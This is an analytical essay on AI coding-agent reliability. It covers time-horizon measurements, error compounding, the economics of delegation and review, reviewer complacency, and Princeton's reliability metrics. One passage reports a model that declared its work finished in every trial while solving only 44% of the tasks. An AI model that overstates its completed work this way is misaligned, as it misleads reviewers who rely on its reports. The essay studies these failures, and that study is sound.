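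The claim that a model can't recover from a mistake is even weaker, because a model can write a wrong line, notice the problem and correct it. A coding assistant also receives text it didn't write, such as error messages, which can help it recover.

Sinha and colleagues instead accept the formula and argue that compounding also magnifies the benefit of reducing errors. Halving a small error rate doubles the length of task an assistant can do. An exponential decline can also be slow enough that it hardly matters. With one fatal error per million tokens, a 10,000-token program is right 99% of the time.

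LeCun's argument therefore doesn't prove that long tasks are out of reach, but it still applies to mistakes that nobody notices, because those accumulate as a task gets longer.

### Ord's half-life model

It is hard to count the steps in a real coding task or estimate how likely each one is to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured tasks by how long they take a person. The model assumes a constant hazard, meaning the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life.

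If h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives:

t = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32). This is consistent with the chance of completing three tasks in a row at 80% each, which is about half (0.8^3 = 0.51). The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon (ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.0145). An agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks would therefore be 80% reliable on tasks of just under 4 hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

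The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both days'. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as a more complicated one, but didn't run a formal statistical comparison.

### What METR measured

The data came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Task length means how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent can work by itself.

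METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% ones, compared with the third that Ord's half-life model predicts. The table compares three models with that prediction. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life |
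|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | 3 hours 52 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured by 20 March 2026. METR estimated that it would finish about half of 12-hour tasks, but would finish four out of five only if the tasks were around an hour long. A manager who heard only that it could do 12-hour tasks might reasonably have given it half a day's work and expected it to finish.

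These figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The same update raised GPT-5's estimate from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because METR had changed the set of tasks.

The gap between the two horizons also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's result as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although that would be a better performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. This happened because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which pushes the two horizons apart. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If a single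 curve made both changes in full to Opus 4.6's result, its 50% horizon would be less than four times its 80% horizon, which is not far from Ord's prediction.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better for showing that agents are improving than for deciding whether to trust one with a three-hour task.

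The agents were also becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

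Most of METR's earlier tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. A developer who knows the codebase might need much less time.

A horizon doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended partly on the task and partly on chance.

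METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Estimates of it are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, extending the half-life model's curve gives about 10 minutes, while extending METR's own curve gives less than half a minute. Neither figure is a measurement, so a team that needs 99% reliability has to test the assistant on its own work.

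### Does the failure rate change during a task?

If the half-life model were exactly right, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon. Because the measured gap is wider, some researchers concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord changed position in 2026 and wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". An analysis by Gus Hamilton the same year also suggested a decline, and found that it was even stronger for people than for AI models.

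Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task. Over the whole set, though, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, a nearly sevenfold gap. The hard tasks quickly pull the success rate below 80%, and the easy ones then keep it near 50% for hours. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

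Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs showed a clear decline in the failure rate during a task. For the five leading models in the older data, the failure rate seemed to rise. But this calculation assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one, and Zhao's own experiment with chains of calculations found a case where that is false. Nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a real coding task.

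Tasks that take people longer aren't always much harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

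People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. In METR's 2025 data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation is that the data combine people of different abilities.

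A comment on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that models had basically caught up with people on this measure by Claude 4.5. That may reflect real progress at long tasks, but occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, so a model can look more human partly because it sometimes fails at something trivial.

### Ten models on short and long tasks

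Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how success changes with task length on 396 tasks in four groups, from less than 5 minutes of human work to more than 2 hours. They ran ten open models three times on each task in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs.

The study uses four measures. The first is pass^k for each length group. The second, the graceful degradation score, gives partial credit, so an agent that completes half of a task, weighted by importance, scores 0.5. The third compares how much results vary on long and short tasks, but it mostly reflects the pass rates, since results can't vary much when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The fourth detects "meltdowns", in which an agent starts switching between tools without a clear pattern.

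This table shows the average partial-credit scores.

| Human time | Software | Web research | Document processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores barely changed. Part of the explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an assistant needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The scores are therefore consistent with the idea that the number of steps matters more than the time a person would take.

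Models also varied widely around these averages. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 still completed about 80% of the longest tasks. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also had the most meltdowns, so an erratic run doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak. Giving the agent a scratchpad for its own notes didn't improve any model's partial-credit score on the longer tasks and lowered it for six of the ten.

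Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. To predict a model's success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, they raise its rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than this prediction, which seems to count against the claim. Mistral 24B, for example, had a predicted rate of 30% and an actual rate of 63%. Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted, with 22% instead of 33%. The fourth power is also only a guess at how many more steps the longer tasks have. These tasks take people at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and with a sixth power all ten models do better than predicted. The claim has more support on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, where about half of the models fall below the predicted rate.

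Their explanation is that one error makes the next more likely, but that can't make complete success rarer if a single error is already enough to fail the task. A simpler explanation for the steep falls is that longer software tasks contain harder steps, some of them at the start. With GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The harness also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which probably affected long tasks more.

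### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that compounding can be almost entirely prevented in the right conditions. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. An assistant that gets 99.9% of moves right has effectively no chance of finishing without an error.

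MAKER makes a separate request to the model for each move. The prompt contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. It throws away any answer that is too long or badly formatted, because those often come from reasoning that has gone wrong.

If the right answer has probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

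p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Here k is the required lead. With p at 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle succeeds 99.9% of the time. MAKER got every move right with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would be affordable in theory.

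The errors were slightly linked. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially when the system kept long or badly formatted answers. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

Ordinary coding seldom meets the conditions that made this work. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the right strategy and divided the task into equal, tiny steps in advance, but a developer often wants the assistant to work out the steps. The relevant state of a codebase may also be spread over dozens of files, whereas the position of 20 disks fits in a short prompt.

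Voting is also harder with code. A program can count answers to "which disk moves next?" because correct ones are identical, but two correct versions of a function rarely match word for word, so the system needs another way to tell whether they do the same thing. If most of the answers are based on the same misunderstanding of the request, voting will select a wrong one, however many answers the system collects.

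The closest everyday equivalent is probably a mechanical change repeated in many places, such as replacing an old logging function in 500 files. A developer can write the rule once, give each file to a fresh run of the model and compare the results exactly. But a short script would often do the job without a model, as it would for the Towers of Hanoi.

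## When reliability decides usefulness and when peak capability does

A developer who gives a task to a coding assistant doesn't have to write the code, but does have to describe the task, review the result and deal with any failures. Whether this saves time depends on the assistant's reliability when failures are hard to spot and have serious consequences. If someone can easily recognise a correct result with certainty, failed attempts hardly matter, and usefulness depends on peak capability instead.

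### When delegating a task pays

Delegating a task pays when:

a + r + (1 − p)[dF + (1 − d)L] < H

Here p and d are probabilities, and the other symbols are amounts of the developer's time:

- H is the time to do the task by hand;
- a is the time to ask for it;
- r is the time to review the result;
- p is the chance that the assistant succeeds;
- d is the chance that review catches a failure;
- F is the cost of a caught failure;
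- L is the cost of a missed failure.

The square brackets hold the average cost of a failure. Solving for p gives the break-even success rate:

p = 1 − (H − a − r) / (dF + (1 − d)L)

Suppose a change would take an hour by hand, but 5 minutes to request from an assistant and 10 to review, so a success saves 45 minutes. Review catches 90% of failures, and the developer spends an hour redoing each of those by hand. If a missed failure adds 600 minutes of work, perhaps because someone has to trace a bug after release, the average failure adds 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 114 minutes. The assistant then saves time overall only if its success rate is above 1 − 45/114, or about 61%. If a missed failure adds 6,000 minutes, for example because it corrupts customers' records, the average failure adds 654 minutes and the break-even rate rises to about 93%.

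| Cost of a missed failure | Break-even success rate | Average cost at 80% success | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 61% | 38 minutes | 21 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 93% | 146 minutes | 48 minutes | 22 minutes |

In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses a simpler rule, defining the net gain as the time saved on a draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted. This rule leaves out the mistakes that get past the check. At a 93% success rate in the expensive case, missed failures affect only 0.7% of tasks but account for 42 of the 61 minutes the average task takes.

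The quality of review also matters a great deal. If review catches only half of the failures, the break-even rate rises from 61% to 86% when missed failures do less harm, and from 93% to 98.5% when they do more. If asking and reviewing together take an hour, delegation saves no time even with an assistant that never fails.

The formula favors working by hand in one way, because it assumes that developers make no mistakes. If the developer also has a 1% chance of making an unnoticed 6,000-minute mistake, working by hand takes 120 minutes on average, and the break-even rate falls from 93% to 84%.

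Because L is an average, a team should assess separately any failure it couldn't recover from, as Rabanser and colleagues do with bounded harm.

### Harder tasks or fewer failures

An assistant can become more useful by succeeding more often at tasks it already does, or by doing harder tasks for the first time. For example, raising the success rate on one-hour tasks from 80% to 95% can save 17 minutes per task.

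Suppose a new model also succeeds at half of the tasks that take a developer eight hours. Each task takes 15 minutes to request and an hour to review, and if the developer catches a failure, they spend eight hours doing the work by hand. If a missed failure still adds 600 minutes, a delegated task takes 321 minutes on average instead of 480. That saves 159 minutes, as much as the gain in reliability saves on about nine one-hour tasks. A team with plenty of long tasks would therefore gain more from the new capability, even though the assistant fails at half of them.

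If a missed failure leads to 6,000 minutes of lost time, delegating the same long task takes 591 minutes on average, so doing it by hand is faster. Delegating the harder tasks saves no time until the assistant succeeds at about 61% of them. The improvement on one-hour tasks, however, makes them worth delegating, saving 12 minutes per task.

Reliability doesn't always matter more than peak capability, but it is most likely to when missing a failure would have serious consequences.

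### When a team can review less

Review is worth doing as long as:

r < (1 − p) × d × (L − F)

The right-hand side is the average time that review saves by catching failures early. In the example, review takes more time than it saves once the success rate exceeds about 98% if a missed failure wastes 600 minutes, or about 99.8% if it wastes 6,000.

Usefulness can therefore rise suddenly after a long period of slow gains. In the less time-consuming case, raising reliability from 96.5% to 98% cuts the average time per task from 19 minutes to 17. The next equal increase, to 99.5%, cuts it to 8 minutes because the developer no longer has to review the code. The developer can then delegate about twice as many tasks a day.

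Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, found similar jumps in a more general model. In their model, a worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check. More checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The best choice is to do everything by hand, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking, and a tiny change in the worker's ability can switch it from one to another. The switch becomes gradual if each additional bit of delegation is more trouble than the last, which is probably closer to how a real team works.

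Predictable failures can have the same effect without any change in the average success rate. Suppose a missed failure loses the team 6,000 minutes and the assistant succeeds 90% of the time. Delegating everything then takes an average of 80 minutes per task, longer than working by hand. But suppose half of the tasks change forms, where the assistant succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the other half change payments, where it succeeds 80.1% of the time. A team that knows this can delegate only the forms, at about 16 minutes each with review, and save an average of 22 minutes per task across all its work.

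Skipping review would save another five minutes per form. But the team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Few teams have that evidence, so most should probably keep the review.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to illustrate the value of knowing where a tool fails. Half of the bridge's spans are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who tolerates at most 6 metres shouldn't cross blindly, but someone who can see the supports can still use the short spans. Doubling the number of supports makes every span shorter, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This is one reason a model with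 better average scores can keep surprising its users. Gans also shows that users learn a tool's weak spots slowly when tasks differ in many ways, which fits the experience of the Answer.AI team, which couldn't predict Devin's failures.

### Why people check less carefully

The calculations so far assume that review catches the same share of failures however rare they are. But people tend to pay less attention to a system that nearly always works, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, cites a 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people missed more of an automated system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone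 doesn't prevent it.

If reviewers become complacent, a more reliable assistant can take up more of their team's time. Suppose the success rate rises from 95% to 98%, but reviewers catch only 50% of failures instead of 90%. The share of tasks with a missed failure doubles, from 0.5% to 1%. If each missed failure takes up 6,000 minutes, the average time per task rises from 48 minutes to 76.

Some evidence suggests that this happens with AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over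 a similar period.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. But reviewers mostly comment when they find problems, so better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. To settle the question, someone would have to count the faults that reviewers missed.

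Reviewers may also have too much to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while the number of review comments per thousand lines fell. That number also fell for pull requests with no sign of AI use, which suggests that workload is at least part of the cause.

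A confident message from the assistant can lead developers to check its work less carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes an experienced developer who skipped a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary. Such summaries are weak evidence that the work is correct. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports a test in which one model submitted finished work in every trial, but only 44% of it solved the task.

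A better model's mistakes may also be harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared models on short programming problems with simple tests. About 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the tests, compared with 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B. GPT-4o was still the better choice because it wrote far fewer wrong programs, but a team that switches to a stronger model shouldn't assume its old checks will catch the same share of failures.

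### Who pays for a missed failure

A developer can also have a selfish reason to skip review. Suppose a missed failure takes up 6,000 minutes of the company's time, but only 600 of those fall on the developer who delegated the task. At a 99% success rate, skipping review reduces the developer's own average time per task from 16 minutes to 11, but raises the company's from 22 minutes to 65, which is more than the task would have taken by hand.

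The model by Huang and colleagues has the same conflict. They show that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are bad at checking it, because they delegate more to it. As an illustration, they fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with help. The AI alone matched the experts on 14. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but a worker whose employer rewards speed might well prefer working with the AI.

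Unreliable output can also create work for colleagues or customers, who may have to check or redo it. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that productivity studies miss this extra work when they measure only the person using the AI.

### Whether checking will get cheaper

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of producing work with AI will fall much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on scarce human time and experience. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code found users first because people can check the results in seconds. For longer and riskier tasks, they expect companies to deploy more and more work that nobody has properly checked.

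AI might do the checking as well. Tom Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) suggests that models may be better at refereeing academic papers than at writing them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human review entirely, partly because their SWE-bench scores have risen quickly. Those scores are fair evidence that agents can write working code, but much weaker evidence that they can notice what is wrong with it.

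AI review has had mixed results so far. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers were given AI-written reviews. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. AI judges can also make the same mistake as one another. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. On a set of difficult science questions, however, taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

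A team can also ask for work that is easier to review. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared ordinary requests with ones that spelled out the task, the agent's authority and the evidence it had to return. Across 64 runs on small tasks, the detailed requests made the work easier to review but did not make it correct more often, and the runs cost more. Such requests can therefore reduce r or raise d without changing p.

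### Where peak capability decides

The strongest objection to putting reliability first comes from tasks whose results can be checked quickly and exactly. The relevant measure for these tasks is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. An assistant that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Going from 0% to 5% makes the task possible, while going from 5% to 50% mostly reduces the computing bill, by lowering the average number of attempts from 20 to 2.

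Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, but nobody had written a complete version that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

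According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The AI agents made mistakes throughout, including false intermediate statements, several of which other agents caught before anyone tried to prove them. These mistakes did not harm the result, because Lean checked all 29,511 theorems used in the final proof. If each theorem had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong and nothing had checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. Because of Lean's check, a reader has to trust only Lean, the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

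Even this kind of check can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a nonsensical proof pass in Lean. That proof passed only because it also depended on Lean's compiler, an extra assumption that appears when a user lists what a proof depends on. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions, and two independent checkers accepted it.

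Attempts to make code faster can be checked in a similar way, since a computer can measure the code's speed. Google DeepMind (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a system in which models propose programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. It found a way to speed up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which VentureBeat reports cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that a logistics company improved its routes by 10.4%. These are the best results of many attempts, which is the right basis for judging usefulness here because a company uses only the best program. However, the measure has to cover everything that matters. When AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips, the chip's designers confirmed that the new version was still correct.

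Failure is acceptable in a throwaway prototype for a different reason, which is that missed mistakes do little harm. Suppose a developer wants a rough version of a screen to show colleagues, doesn't review the code, and loses an hour if it doesn't work. If asking the assistant takes 5 minutes and building the screen by hand takes an hour, delegating saves time on average at any success rate above about 8%. This no longer holds if the team later puts the prototype into the product.

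A search for ideas works similarly. A developer who asks for ten possible causes of a slow program needs only one to be right, if each is quick to test. Developers already discard a lot of what assistants produce. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real sessions and found that only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version the user saved.

### Why most production code lacks an exact check

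Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A request such as "let customers pause their subscriptions" is much less exact. Someone has to decide what happens to a discount that expires during the pause, or to a payment already under way. Often nobody has thought about these cases until the code handles them badly, so a machine has no exact specification to check the code against. A maintainer may also reject code that passes the tests.

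An exact check also covers only the properties written into the statement being checked. Anthropic notes that its proof isn't yet in a form that Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs, would accept. A company needs its code to be secure, fast enough and easy to change later, but rarely has a formal definition of any of these.

More software could get exact checks as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Good candidates include compilers, encryption and file formats, which already have fairly precise rules. Peak capability would then matter more than it does now. But for most business software, people would still have to decide exactly what the program should do. Google Cloud explains that AlphaEvolve users also have to define the evaluator.

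### When repeated attempts don't help

A flawed check limits what extra attempts can achieve, because every attempt is also another chance for a wrong result to pass. If the check never rejects correct work and catches a share d of failures, the chance that an accepted result is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Iyengar shows that the overall success rate on a task can't exceed this ceiling, however many attempts the assistant makes. If a check catches 95% of failures, the ceiling is 69% on a task where a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but only 17% where a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore work less well on harder tasks, even though those tasks seem to need them more.

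Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect with models of that period. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if the attempts were free. With a weak model and a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

A check that rejects good work causes the opposite problem. In another of Iyengar's datasets, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of issues with one attempt each. When an AI checker had to approve each fix first, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

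Even a perfect check can't help if the assistant fails in the same way every time. An assistant that doesn't know about an unwritten company rule will probably break it on the fiftieth run as well as the first. In Iyengar's mathematics example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

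Switching to another model is of only limited help, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on the 500 issues in SWE-Bench-Verified and found 26 issues that none of them solved, though some of those issues may have faulty tests.

Repeated failure suggests that a model may be unable to solve a problem. Suppose, as a simplification of the Llama example, that the model can never solve those 44 problems and has the same chance of solving each of the other 84 on any attempt. After five failures on a problem picked at random, there is about an 88% chance that it is one of the 44. At that point a developer would usually do better to supply missing information or take over the task than to run the model again.

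## Experiments that run the same task many times

Repeated runs show whether an assistant that has done a task once can do it again reliably. In a large programming experiment in October 2026, the two leading models did some tasks perfectly in every run. On more than half of the tasks, they never fully succeeded in any run. On the rest, they succeeded a little under half the time.

τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues, introduced the measure pass^k. In its tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a database to issue refunds, change bookings or process cancellations. GPT-4o was far less likely to complete a task on all eight tries than on a single try. Few developers would choose that model today, but later studies have continued to use pass^k.

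### Twelve measures at Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measured reliability in twelve ways. Their February 2026 version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the final version covers 15. Each model attempted two sets of tasks five times. One was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other was 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

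The team then reran the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changed data formats. The twelve measures fall into the four groups described at the start.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well success holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
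| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined score |
| Bounded harm | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three groups. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the ones tested.

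### Correcting the consistency formula

For a developer, the most important of the twelve is probably outcome consistency, and the February version calculated it wrongly. For each task, the formula was:

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

Here p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and s² is the sample variance of the results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The formula was meant to compare the spread of the results with the largest spread possible at that success rate.

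For pass/fail results, however, the sample variance of K runs equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1), so with five runs the fraction is 1.25 whenever the runs disagree. The formula then gives −0.25, which the researchers' code replaced with 0. The average over all tasks was therefore just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the current results, credits four readers with spotting the mistake. The corrected formula uses the variance actually observed, p̂(1 − p̂), and in effect divides it by 1/4, the largest value it can have at any success rate:

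1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | February score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The February figures are still usable if readers interpret them as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. In their post about the study, Rabanser and colleagues reported this share, which they call outcome consistency, as 30% to 75%.

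The new formula has problems too. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and occasionally all agree. The score also now depends on accuracy, so some of a highly accurate agent's consistency is automatic. If an agent's chance of success rose from 80% to 95% on every task, its true consistency score would rise from 0.36 to 0.81.

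But accuracy can't fully explain outcome consistency. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 80% of the time. If it had the same chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency over five runs would be around 0.5, but it scores 0.85. It must nearly always succeed on some tasks and nearly always fail on others.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

In the February results, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, while reliability rose by only 0.03, according to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*. On τ-bench, reliability seems to have risen about half as fast as accuracy. In *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, Kahn (2026) reports that reliability rose half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one seventh as fast on τ-bench. Kahn appears to have swapped the two benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found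 slower progress on GAIA. These rates are rough because they include the faulty consistency scores.

Princeton University reports the same general pattern after the correction. Newer models were noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows reliability of 0.79 and accuracy of 62.8% on one benchmark, probably GAIA, and reliability of 0.89 and accuracy of 79.5% on the other. The tracker doesn't yet cover the GPT-6 models.

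Comparing yearly gains exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because even bad agents score fairly high on reliability. Across the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has a reliability of 0.69. The most accurate one succeeds 80% of the time and has a reliability of 0.85. It fails about 76% less often than the least accurate agent, and its reliability is about half as far from a perfect score of 1, so reliability still lags, but by much less than a factor of seven.

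Rabanser and colleagues admit that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their guess is reasonable, but their data don't test it.

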